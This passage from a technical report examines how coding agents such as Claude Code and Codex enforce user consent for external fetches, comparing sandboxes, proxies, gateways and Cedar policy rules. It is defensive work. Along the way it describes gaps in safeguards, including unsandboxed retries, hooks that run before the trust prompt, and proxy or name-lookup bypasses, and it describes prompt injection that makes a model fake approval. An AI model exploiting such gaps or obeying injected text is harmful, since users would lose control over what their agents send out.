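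A web-fetch tool could have the precondition that a current grant covers the request, and the postcondition that the result lists every address the tool contacted. When a result breaks its postcondition, SOTERIA aborts the run because the contract has turned out to be wrong. That is too late for a redirect, because the tool has already sent the request. The tool should therefore stop at each redirect and return the new address to the harness, which can check the precondition again before any request goes to that address.

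In tests on 207 tasks with four models, He and colleagues recorded no violations of their rules. With the competing guardrails, at most 93% of the runs in any benchmark were free of violations, and many of those runs failed to complete the task. These results show that software can reliably enforce such formulas once they exist. They are weaker evidence that the formulas were right, because the same formulas defined what counted as a violation. The three benchmarks needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas. A model wrote the first drafts, people checked them over a few hours per benchmark, and the researchers still found rules to correct and add during the final audit.

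Their check for missing rules also needs widening before it is used for consent. They went through each policy clause by clause to confirm that every enforceable rule about *changing* something had a formula. A fetch usually counts as reading, so the check could miss a rule about fetches.

### Can a model write the specification?

People already use models to draft these rules, so it matters how often the drafts preserve the meaning of the original sentence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. Its main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct on one benchmark.

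Those figures come from *Planetarium*, by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). They asked models to translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into PDDL, a standard language for planning software. An algorithm checked whether each translation described the same problem as a reference version. GPT-4o's output was valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but correct in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model, a version of Gemma 2, reached 34.2%. Many errors came from models adding object types that the task's definitions didn't use.

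These numbers are out of date for current models. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave newer models about 60 problems from the same benchmark and up to two chances to repair their answers. GPT-5.5 was correct in 93% of cases, or 98% when it also saw a worked example, and Opus 4.7 was correct in all of them. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that all six models they tested correctly translated more than 92% of informal goals written by video game testers.

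The success carries over only partly to policies, because a policy has to settle cases that its text never mentions, while a description of stacked blocks is complete. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into Cedar, a language for access rules, on 200 requirements with known correct policies. A model working directly from the text produced a policy equivalent to the correct one in 66.0% of cases. The same model reached 89.0% when the system first broke the requirement into small statements, had a reviewer approve each one, and checked the finished policy against them. The direct method did much worse on real requirements documents, where the model also had to choose the vocabulary. It correctly decided only 109 of the 253 requests that its vocabulary could express, compared with 268 of 270 for the reviewed approach.

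Vocabulary errors are especially dangerous because later checks use the same vocabulary. In one of the team's examples, members of a band may download its album. If the vocabulary records only that someone is a "band member", members of every other band may download it too, and no later check can detect the mistake. The equivalent mistake here would be to record consent as a yes-or-no flag on the user, so that approving one website approves them all.

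Automatic checks catch some drafting errors. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns agent instructions and tool definitions into Cedar rules, then tests them for bad syntax, unknown terms and contradictions. A rule can pass these tests and still have the wrong meaning, so the system also has a model judge the meaning. Such judges need checking too, since one based on the older GPT-4.1-mini agreed with Rosa and colleagues' own verdicts in 13 of 24 cases. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) adds a human step: a model translates each finished rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence, and a person reviews the rules that the system flags, but not the misreadings it misses.

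None of these Cedar tests covers rules with expiry and revocation, which depend on earlier events, so the accuracy figures may be too optimistic for the consent property. For a single promise, it is worth having a person write the formula or check every clause of a model's draft. People find example traces easier to judge than logic, so the reviewer should decide the right verdicts for traces such as A, B and C before running the formula on them. Trace B is a good first test because a draft that omits revocation will wrongly accept it.

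## Choosing where the property is enforced

A correct formula has no effect unless a component, called the enforcement point, evaluates it before each request and can block requests that fail. An agent product has several places to put an enforcement point, but only part of the traffic passes through most of them. It is therefore useful to check which routes to a fetch are covered by the boundary in any published design.

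### Which routes each boundary covers

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container built with gVisor, a layer between a program and the host's operating-system kernel. Each session gets a temporary file system. Because none of the code runs on the user's machine, most of the security work before launch went into protecting Anthropic's own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another. The code can't access the user's laptop, which keeps the laptop safe but makes the design unsuitable for a product that has to edit files there.

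Claude Code does have to edit them, and it has two boundaries. Permission rules apply to every tool, but the harness evaluates them before the call runs, based on the text of the call. The operating-system sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) restricts a shell command while it runs, so it still holds if the command does more than its name suggests. This sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a stronger option, which is to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime (a package that applies the built-in sandbox's isolation to any program).

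Cowork sessions run in Anthropic's cloud by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Existing desktop deployments can still run them locally, where code runs in a virtual machine and the rest of the product runs directly on the user's computer.

Codex's sandbox, approval policy and optional network proxy are separate controls, and none can replace another. OpenAI requires approval for actions that cross the sandbox's limits, and its reviewer agent looks only at actions that already need approval. Under the on-request policy, if a user turns on network access for commands but leaves the proxy off, a sandboxed command can fetch from any address without an approval prompt.

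In the table below, "call" means the boundary can block the tool call but doesn't monitor the requests that follow. "Test" means the companies' descriptions don't settle the answer.

| Boundary | Shell command | Web-fetch tool | Local MCP server | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai container | Yes | Test | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Claude Code permission rules | Call | Call | Call | No |
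| Claude Code shell sandbox | Yes | No | No | No |
| Boundary around the whole Claude Code process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cowork virtual machine (local sessions) | Yes | No | No | Test |
| Cowork cloud sandbox | Yes | Test | No | Test |
| Codex sandbox and network proxy | Yes | No | No | Test |

Only the whole-process boundary has a "yes" in every column. It should also cover startup, because it is in place before Claude Code reads any project file. With this boundary in place, a hook that ran before the trust prompt, as happened in the defects Anthropic fixed, could have reached only the hosts the boundary allows.

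Remote MCP servers and web searches run by the model provider are missing from the table because their fetches start outside the local machine. A local network boundary can block the connection to a remote MCP server, but it can't block a provider-run search separately, because the search request travels over the same connection as the rest of the conversation. Only a permission rule or a tool setting can stop the search without cutting off the conversation.

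### How a proxy sees a shell command's connection

Suppose a sandboxed command in Claude Code tries to download release notes from docs.example.

1. The command has no network connection of its own. On Linux it runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no link to the outside. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
2. Claude Code runs the proxy on the same machine but outside the sandbox, and sets environment variables that direct programs to it. The download program asks the proxy to connect to docs.example.
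3. The proxy compares the hostname with the denied and allowed domains. If neither list settles the matter, what happens next depends on the mode. In Manual mode, the command waits while the user decides.
4. If the answer is yes, the proxy looks up the site's numeric address and connects. Since version 2.1.284 it refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine.

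The missing network connection enforces the property, and the environment variables are only a convenience. A program that ignores the variables, as most database drivers do, can't connect at all, even to an allowed host. This is annoying for the user, but it is the right way to fail.

The order of the steps also settles how the proxy handles name lookups and redirects, two questions from the definition of a fetch. The proxy looks up a name only after it passes the domain check, so it doesn't send a refused hostname to a name server. If docs.example redirects the program to files.example, the program has to ask the proxy for a new connection, which the proxy checks separately. Trace C from the previous section therefore stops before the unapproved request.

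Because traffic is usually encrypted, the proxy can read the hostname of a request but not the page, operation, account or data. It therefore cannot enforce a property over whole requests, which is how files left Cowork through an approved domain. The program inside the sandbox supplies that hostname, and Anthropic warns that it may be able to reach a different host from the one it names. An experimental setting lets the proxy decrypt traffic, but only to insert credentials that the command never receives, not to filter content. A company can substitute its own proxy that inspects contents, but Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and local-address check don't apply to traffic sent there, so the replacement has to supply them.

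Codex's proxy has a related weakness. It checks that a hostname resolves to a public address before allowing it, but the name could resolve to a different address by the time the connection opens. OpenAI therefore calls the check best-effort and recommends controls at a lower network layer for anyone who expects hostile name servers.

How long an approval lasts depends on how the user or the harness gives it. Choosing "Yes" at Claude Code's network prompt opens the host for the rest of the session, and "don't ask again" saves a rule for later sessions. In auto mode, from version 2.1.271, the model instead attaches a list of hosts to each command. The classifier reviews the command and the list together, and its approval ends when the command does. This is the closest of the three to a one-time grant, although a model gives it. In the mode that bypasses permissions, unless a strict allowlist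 is on, the proxy allows unlisted hosts without asking. A test of the sandbox in Manual mode is therefore weak evidence of how the sandbox behaves when permissions are bypassed.

### Why the shell sandbox leaves out Claude Code's other tools

Claude Code sandboxes each shell command as it starts, but the harness itself runs outside the sandbox. The web-fetch tool runs inside the harness process, so it is outside the sandbox too. Anthropic's reason is that built-in tools don't start arbitrary programs, so permission rules can control them by path or domain. This is plausible for the web-fetch tool, but it can't justify leaving command hooks and local MCP servers outside the sandbox, because they are separate programs that run with the user's full access.

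Adding a host to the sandbox's allowed domains doesn't restrict the web-fetch tool, and neither does the strict allowlist. But a rule that allows the web-fetch tool to visit a domain also opens that domain to sandboxed commands. When a user answers "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves the answer as a web-fetch rule, so one approval covers both routes. This is compatible with the consent property only if the person approving understands that both are covered.

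The scope also changes over time. An older edition of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation listed Bash commands and their child processes as sandboxed, and only the file tools and computer use (the feature with which Claude operates the user's desktop) as excluded. The current edition adds PowerShell commands and the Monitor tool's commands to the sandbox. It also lists many more exclusions, including web tools, hooks, MCP servers, language servers and the helper command that fills the status line. An inventory built from the older list would have missed several routes.

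Even shell commands can leave the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, subject to approval. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry without a prompt, so a rule written to avoid interruptions can let the command run without the network limit. Users can turn these retries off, but before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn them back on. Anthropic changed the precedence so that a project's settings can no longer override a user's choice to turn retries off.

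To claim that every shell command the model runs goes through the proxy, an administrator has to turn on the sandbox, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and turn off retries outside the sandbox. The administrator also has to lock the domain list to keep anyone from widening it. Even then, developers can list commands in their own settings that run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic provides no lock that reserves this list for administrators. A company that needs the guarantee to hold despite these exceptions has to put another boundary around Claude Code.

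The network limit also depends on file permissions, because a sandboxed command that could edit Claude Code's settings could add a hook that runs unsandboxed, with no network limit, at the next launch. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to its settings files, even in directories where the command may otherwise write. The sandbox runtime used by itself protects fewer of these files, so Anthropic tells users to add deny rules for the remaining configuration paths.

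### What a single enforcement point saves

Suppose two things are true of a product:

- Every external request passes through one component, *P*.
- *P* forwards a request only while a current grant covers it.

The consent property then holds in every run, regardless of what the model proposed or which route the request took. A setting can break the property only by changing what *P* does or by opening a way around *P*. For this property, a proof or thorough test of *P* can replace tests of all the other settings.

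Enforcing a property outside the agent can greatly reduce the number of configurations to check. The earlier count for Codex, without plugins, was 24,480. If Codex runs on machines whose only network connection leads to a company gateway, and the gateway reads none of Codex's settings, then the sandbox mode, approval policy, reviewer, surface and choice of agent or subagent can't affect whether the gateway allows a request. The operating system still matters because someone has to check on each of the three that no other connection exists. Web search also matters because OpenAI's servers fetch the pages, so only the traffic to OpenAI passes through the gateway. That leaves 3 × 4 = 12 combinations of operating system and web search setting, or three if the administrator disables web search, plus the tests of the gateway itself.

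This gateway would, however, enforce a slightly different property. It has no access to the approvals a user gives in Codex, so the administrator has to approve hosts in advance by listing them. Claude Code's built-in proxy can act on a user's answer because the same product runs both the prompt and the proxy.

The saving disappears if any route avoids *P*, and a single setting can look like a single enforcement point without being one. Claude Desktop, in the edition for companies that obtain the model through their own provider, has one list of allowed hosts. According to Anthropic, its effect depends on the type of session:

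| Request to a host missing from a non-empty list | Cowork and Chat | Code sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Web-fetch tool | Refused, including after a redirect | Not blocked by the list; no prompt in Auto mode |
| Shell command | Refused, unless a plugin declared the host for its own tool | Refused in the sandbox; allowed on Windows, where no sandbox runs |
| Local MCP server | Not checked | Not checked |
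| Search run by the model provider | Not checked | Not checked |

New Code sessions start in Auto mode by default, so an administrator who saw Cowork refuse a fetch while testing the list could easily draw the wrong conclusion about Code. An empty list and a missing list also have different effects. If the list is missing on a device configured only through a local file, Cowork refuses every fetch, but Code by default puts no limit on shell commands.

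Anthropic's documents don't quite agree on this. *Security and data handling*, written for government agencies, states that the harness checks every web fetch against the allowlist, and refers readers to the page that the table above is drawn from for details. The government edition also has a Code tab, so a reviewer at an agency should try to fetch from an unlisted host in a Code session before relying on either description.

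### How Cowork's boundary moved

The first version of Cowork came close to having a single boundary. The agent loop, the code it ran and the local MCP servers were all inside a virtual machine, which had its own Linux kernel and could access only the folders the user had selected and Claude's configuration folder. No process outside the virtual machine could let a command run outside it. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a tired user or a persuasive injected instruction can cause a command to run outside the sandbox.

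Under this design, Cowork stopped working altogether whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault. It also moved the local MCP servers to the host because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when the machine's software changed, and sometimes needed programs on the host.

After the loop moved to the host, the virtual machine still controls the files and network that executed shell commands can reach. Anthropic says the move had minimal security impact for this reason, but web fetches and file operations moved to the host too. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that a permission system in the application now enforces the company's network settings for them. When the virtual machine is down, shell commands fail but web tools keep working,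 so fetches no longer depend on it. A mistake in the application's check could therefore be enough to let a fetch through, whereas before the move the virtual machine's network filter would also have had to fail.

Local MCP servers lost more protection and can make requests that neither the virtual machine nor the host list controls. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and leaves administrators to decide which ones to permit. The security company Pluto Security notes that computer use also runs on the host.

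Cloud sessions put the loop and the code back inside one sandbox. All traffic leaving it passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, and Enterprise organisations start with no network access. Anthropic still makes connector calls from its own servers, which keeps the connectors' credentials out of the sandbox but also means their requests bypass the sandbox's proxy. A session can also reach the user's computer through the desktop app. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local MCP servers, the browser and computer use among the features that work this way. So a session can run in the cloud without every fetch passing through the cloud proxy. Administrators can remove the local MCP route by disabling local servers on managed devices.

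### Evidence and costs

The best-known figure for sandboxing comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which reports that the Claude Code sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure measures convenience. It counts prompts rather than unapproved fetches, so it is not evidence that the sandbox enforces consent, and Anthropic's engineers may not be typical users. The reduction does explain why people might leave the sandbox on, which they must do for it to protect them.

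In incidents across its products, Anthropic found that the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), gVisor and the Linux system-call filter held up, while its own allowlist proxy failed. This evidence comes from one company and a small number of failures. But there is reason to expect the same pattern even if custom code is at least as well written. Standard components have no information about which account belongs to the current session, so the rules specific to a product end up in the custom part. Developers have to write that part, but they can keep it small and focus most of their testing on it.

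Isolation also makes the agent harder for a company's security staff to monitor. Endpoint detection software monitors processes on employees' computers, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to it as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring. The software can't monitor cloud sessions either, because they don't run on the employee's computer.

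OpenAI (2026) describes a different arrangement for its own use of Codex. Endpoint software flags unusual activity, and Codex's logs record the user's request, the approvals and the proxy's decision. Having two independent records helps testers check consent. If the endpoint software recorded a connection that is missing from the proxy's log, the tester has probably found a route that bypasses the proxy.

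A less obvious drawback of sandboxing is that some tools stop working. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and several common command-line tools fail there on macOS. The usual remedy is to exclude those commands from the sandbox, but each exclusion adds another route to inspect. OpenAI's own rules similarly let Codex run a few commands outside the sandbox without approval, including one that views pull requests on GitHub. That command changes nothing, but it contacts an outside server, so the consent property holds only if the rule counts as an administrator's grant for that request.

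### Which boundary to choose

A permission check adds the least overhead and works on every platform. It receives the name and inputs of the tool the model is trying to call, and it can prompt the user. It may be the only local control for remote MCP servers and provider-run searches. It works poorly for shell commands, because the text of a command doesn't show every request the command will make.

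An operating-system boundary is better for shell commands. It starts quickly, applies to every process a command starts, and doesn't depend on interpreting the command. If hooks or local MCP servers are in use, the boundary should go around the whole process. Anthropic says that the shell sandbox alone isn't sufficient for fully unattended runs. The sandbox runtime doesn't require Docker, but it is still a beta research preview. If its default settings file is missing, it starts without an error or warning and blocks all network access, so a successful launch doesn't prove that the intended rules loaded.

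A gateway suits a company with several agent products, since one set of rules and one log can cover all of them. It works only if all traffic must pass through it. Claude Desktop alone has three parts that make network connections, and Anthropic notes that they don't all find the company's proxy the same way. A firewall should therefore block direct connections, so that a part with the wrong proxy settings fails instead of going around the gateway. OpenAI also distinguishes between MCP servers that connect from the customer's environment and remote ones that connect from OpenAI's service, and a customer's gateway can filter only the first kind.

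A virtual machine gives the strongest separation of the four and is the natural choice when the user can't judge a command. Anthropic chose one for Cowork because office workers shouldn't have to read shell syntax, whereas Claude Code's users usually can. The drawbacks are a slower start, another component that can fail, and less activity visible to endpoint software. A virtual machine also still needs a proxy or firewall, because with unrestricted network access it would not help keep the consent promise.

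If a coding agent must get consent before making external fetches, it is sensible to put a boundary around the whole process that blocks unlisted hosts, and to add permission checks for the searches and remote tools that the boundary can't separate. If a user approves a host that isn't on the boundary's list, the fetch will still fail, which breaks the companion requirement that approved fetches work. The permission prompt should offer only hosts that the boundary would accept, or tell the user that an administrator has to add the host first.

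## Writing rules about single requests in a policy language

The enforcement point, wherever it sits, needs rules for deciding whether to allow a given fetch. If those rules are scattered through the product's code, an auditor has to read the code to find them, and one misplaced "not" can reverse a rule. A policy language puts the rules in separate files, and the product sends each request to an engine that applies them and returns a decision. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a useful example because its designers left out features so that software could prove properties of its rules.

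### How Cedar decides

A Cedar request has four parts, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain. The principal is whoever is asking, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what they want to do it to, and the context holds any other facts the application supplies. For a fetch by a coding agent, the principal could be the user, the action "Fetch" and the resource a web host. Here are two rules:

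```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Fetch", resource)
when { context.grantCoversRequest };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Fetch", resource)
when { context.uploadsFile };
```

The harness sets `grantCoversRequest` to true if it has found a current approval that covers this particular request, and `uploadsFile` to true if the request carries a file. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Suppose a user has approved every kind of request to docs.example until 11:00:

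| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05, read a page on docs.example | Applies | Doesn't apply | Allow |
| 10:06, read a page on files.example | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Deny |
| 10:07, upload a file to docs.example | Applies | Applies | Deny |

Cedar denies the 10:06 request because no rule permits it, which Cedar's documentation calls an implicit deny. It denies the upload even though the user approved it, because a forbid rule overrides any number of permits. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result. Cedar has no general loops, and its rules can't change anything or keep a record of earlier requests. Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a proof assistant, to prove that Cedar's design denies requests by default and that forbid rules always override permit rules.

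Because Cedar has no memory, it can't work out that the user revoked an approval at 10:20. The harness has to do that and pass the answer in `grantCoversRequest`. (AWS also supports Dogwood, a language whose rules can refer to earlier actions.)

The permit rule above stops protecting consent if a colleague adds another rule that lets administrators do anything. One permit is enough, so an administrator's agent could then fetch without approval. A forbid rule is safer:

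```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Fetch", resource)
unless { context has grantCoversRequest &&
         context.grantCoversRequest };
```

No later permit can override this. The `has` test is necessary because, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any rule that causes an error. Without the test, a request with the flag missing would cause an error in the forbid rule, Cedar would ignore the rule, and the administrators' permit would allow the fetch. The test makes a missing flag count as no consent. Cedar's validator, which checks rules against a schema of the available data, requires such a test for any value the schema marks as optional.

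### Who supplies the facts

AWS uses Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, where a gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools. AWS's *Policy Overview* shows how the gateway turns a tool call into a Cedar request. Facts about the user come from their login token, while the tool's arguments, which the model writes, go into `context.input`.

The approval flag in the consent rule has to come from the component that showed the prompt and recorded the user's answer. If the rule read `context.input.userApproved` instead, the model would supply the value. Text on a web page could cause the model to write "true", and Cedar would then treat the request as approved even though the user had not approved it.

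Models also get such values wrong without being attacked. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, had models propose changes to simulated infrastructure that could change while the model was planning. A guard allowed each change only if the record still had the expected version number. Unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions when the guard used the number the model wrote, and in none when it used the number the runtime had recorded. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe change. Models that copied the number faithfully stayed at or below 1.1%. These were small models, so a frontier model would probably do better, but using the runtime's number worked regardless of the model.

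Some values have to come from the model, such as the address to fetch. This is safe if the harness checks the address it will actually contact. An approval's expiry time should come from the harness, and either the harness or the policy could compare it with the clock. AWS's documents are inconsistent about whether AgentCore policies can make this comparison. The overview lists date and time comparisons as unsupported, while *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows a rule that refuses refunds more than 90 days after an order. Anyone who wants the policy to check expiry should first test whether AgentCore supports it.

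### What the analyser can decide

Testing a policy on a few requests leaves all the others unchecked. Cedar's analyser covers them by translating each rule into a logical formula in which the parts of the request are variables. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether a certain kind of request exists. Let P(r) mean that a permit rule applies to request r, and F(r) that a forbid rule does.

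| Question | What the solver looks for | If there is no such request |
|---|---|---|
| Can the permit ever apply? | r with P(r) | The rule is useless |
| Does the permit always apply? | r with not P(r) | The conditions restrict nothing |
| Does the forbid cancel the permit? | r with P(r) and not F(r) | The permit has no effect |
| Does an edit allow more? | r that the new rules allow and the old ones don't | The edit grants nothing new |

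In AWS's examples, a rule that requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum can never apply, and a rule for orders of "at least 100 or fewer than 100" items always applies. In its example of a conflict, one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The second rule forbids every refund that the first permits.

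The edit example is easy to misread. A rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, *unless* the order includes limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only if the order includes limited-edition products *and* has more than 200 items. The rule now has an extra condition, so it looks stricter. Write q for the quantity and L for "includes limited-edition products":

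- Old rule: q ≥ 50 and not L
- New rule: q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)
- Allowed only by the new rule: L and 50 ≤ q ≤ 200

An order for 73 limited-edition items previously didn't get the discount and now does. The extra condition makes the exception apply to fewer orders, so more orders get the discount. No order lost it, so the analyser reports that the new version is more permissive. It reports the refund rule in the same file as equivalent because nobody changed it.

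Because Cedar is so restricted, Cutler and colleagues could design the translation so that the solver always answers such questions correctly. A solver can't always answer them for ordinary program code. On their example applications, encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to do on every edit.

A developer can use the same comparison to check the consent promise. They write a reference policy that permits everything except fetches without `grantCoversRequest` set, then check whether the product's rules allow any request that the reference doesn't. If the rules allow no such request, every fetch that Cedar allows has the flag set. The check covers every request that fits the schema, including ones nobody thought to test, and it catches the administrators' permit described above. The reference policy is only a few lines long, so a person can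 review it properly.

### Hiding tools the agent can never use

AgentCore also uses Cedar when an agent requests the list of available tools. At that point, the gateway has the user's identity but not the arguments the agent might send in a later call. It evaluates the rules with the known values filled in and the rest left open, which is called partial evaluation. If the rules would deny a call to a tool whatever its arguments, the gateway leaves that tool off the list.

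This keeps the agent from wasting steps on calls that would fail. The gateway must also check each call. AWS says an agent can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know exists, but a model could guess a common tool name or read one on a web page. Claude Code has a simpler version of this filter. A deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model's context, while a rule against particular uses leaves it visible.

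The consent flag has to be left unknown during this step. If the harness set it to "no approval yet", the fetch tool would disappear from the list, so the agent could never propose a fetch and the user could never approve one.

### Drafting rules from English

In AgentCore, an administrator can describe a rule in English and have a model draft it in Cedar. The service generates a schema from the tools' descriptions and validates the draft against it. The analyser then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and any errors are used to correct the draft. AWS says this loop makes the drafts significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

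*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often draft rules are defective. Its system compiles a written policy into rules that block a tool call under certain conditions or until some condition holds. The system uses its own rule format rather than Cedar, and its structural checks need no solver. When a 26-billion-parameter model drafted the rules, these checks repaired or rejected 36.7% of 79 drafts for an airline and 13.2% of 53 for a retailer. In a separate test with the checks turned off, 8 of the 14 finished airline rules and 3 of the 5 finished retail rules could not work. One retail draft turned "authenticate the customer first" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated.

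Errors are harder to catch when a rule runs but doesn't mean what the policy intended. A telecoms policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule instead blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they make sense, and it passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the problem by replaying the rule over recorded runs, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

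That kind of replay finds rules that refuse too much, but it is much less useful for finding rules that refuse too little. For example, one travel policy allowed calendar events only with a title and participants that the user had requested, but the rule compiled from it checked only that the user had asked for some change. In one test, the rule let through an event planted by an attacker.

One of NOMOS's automatic repairs removes confirmation requirements from read-only tools, so that users don't have to confirm every status lookup. If the fetch tool is labelled read-only, this repair would break the consent promise, because the compiler would delete the rule requiring consent for fetches.

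Comparing the draft with a reference policy would catch a missing consent rule, but not a mistake in the reference or in the vocabulary both policies share. So the draft still has to match the verdicts a person has already given on example requests.

### Rules in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents mostly use simpler rules than Cedar's. This table compares Cedar with Claude Code's permission rules and the command rules of Codex:

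| | Cedar | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule matches | Principal, action, resource and context | Tool name and a pattern for its input | The first words of a command |
| Possible results | Allow, deny | Allow, ask, deny | Allow, prompt, forbidden |
| If rules disagree | Forbid wins | Deny, then ask, then allow | The strictest wins |
| If no rule matches | Deny | The mode decides | The sandbox and approval policy decide |
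| What "allow" does | Lets the call proceed | Skips the prompt | Skips the prompt and the sandbox |

All three resolve conflicts in favour of the stricter rule, so the order of rules in the file doesn't affect the result. Both coding agents also have a built-in result for asking the user, which Cedar lacks. A harness that uses Cedar can prompt the user after a denial and, if the user agrees, record the grant and resubmit the request.

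The bigger difference is that a Claude Code rule for shell commands matches the text of the command. Claude Code ignores some wrapper programs when matching, such as `timeout`, but not others, such as `npx`, and Anthropic says a deny rule is not a security boundary around the program it names. An analyser could prove that one set of these patterns matches more text than another, but not that it allows more fetches.

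Claude Code also skips some rules that look valid. It ignores any rule in a settings file that is meant to restrict the arguments of an MCP tool, and lists the rule in a dialog when an interactive session starts. Anyone running Claude Code unattended should check for skipped rules with `claude doctor`.

A Codex rule applies to commands that start with a given list of words, and the list can offer alternatives at any position. For example, OpenAI's rules allow `kubectl`, a tool for managing clusters of servers, when the next word is "get", "describe" or "logs". According to OpenAI, a rule that omits the decision defaults to "allow", which can let a command run outside the sandbox with unrestricted network access. Administrators can enforce stricter prefix rules.

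### Two research systems and their results

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses semantic comparison while the agent is working. A model reads the user's task and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. An SMT solver then checks whether each update allows any call that the current rules don't. Progent applies the update automatically if it allows no new calls, and otherwise requires approval. A malicious web page might trick the model into proposing a wider policy, but that policy takes effect only if the approver accepts it.

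Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in emails, files and web pages to hijack an agent. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, every policy expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

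NOMOS starts from an organisation's written policy instead of the user's task, and its rules stay fixed. Its record of the facts comes only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. In the airline tests, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and in the retail tests from 30.8% to 6.9%. The tests used a separate set of hand-written rules for scoring, so NOMOS's rules were not judged against themselves. Still, the two airline rule sets shared at least one mistake, which was to refuse cabin upgrades that the written policy allows.

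Yu and colleagues also ran Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same 26-billion-parameter model for everything:

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Most of the attacks that got past Progent happened on requests like "pay the bill", where the user hadn't named an account, so the rules written from the request couldn't name one either. NOMOS blocked those payments because its policy allowed money to go only to recipients the user had named or paid before. For one bill, it also blocked the legitimate payment because the correct account number appeared only in the bill. The comparison comes from NOMOS's own developers, and with 16 tasks, the difference in how many each system completed isn't statistically significant.

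One of NOMOS's four rules for AgentDojo's office-chat tasks let the agent fetch only web pages whose addresses the user had given. No attack succeeded, but the four rules together cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%, because these tasks often involve opening a link or messaging a channel that the agent has found by reading. Coding agents constantly follow links in documentation, so refusing every unfamiliar address would cause a similar drop. Asking the user about each new address still limits the agent to addresses the user has approved and lets the work continue, though it means more prompts.

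### Where a proof about the policy stops

Even a perfect analysis covers only the requests that reach the policy engine. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes enforcement for traffic through its gateway. If a coding agent's shell commands, built-in fetch tool and rendered images don't go through that gateway, the Cedar rules don't apply to them. Users can add Progent to an existing agent as a proxy without changing code, but the proxy doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools. Developers can cover those too by building Progent into the agent.

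AgentCore's policy engine has a log-only mode for trying out new rules, which records decisions without enforcing them. In that mode, everything the analyser proved about the policy is still true, but forbidden fetches go ahead anyway. The configuration record should therefore include the engine's mode, and a test should confirm that the gateway blocks a forbidden call.

The request also has to describe accurately what will happen. A decision about docs.example doesn't cover a redirect to files.example, so the harness has to send Cedar a new request for each new address. For shell commands, the network proxy can supply the hostname but usually not `uploadsFile`, because the traffic is encrypted. A rule that depends on that value needs a component that can read the traffic before it is encrypted, or should treat an unknown value as an upload.

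## Writing rules that depend on earlier actions

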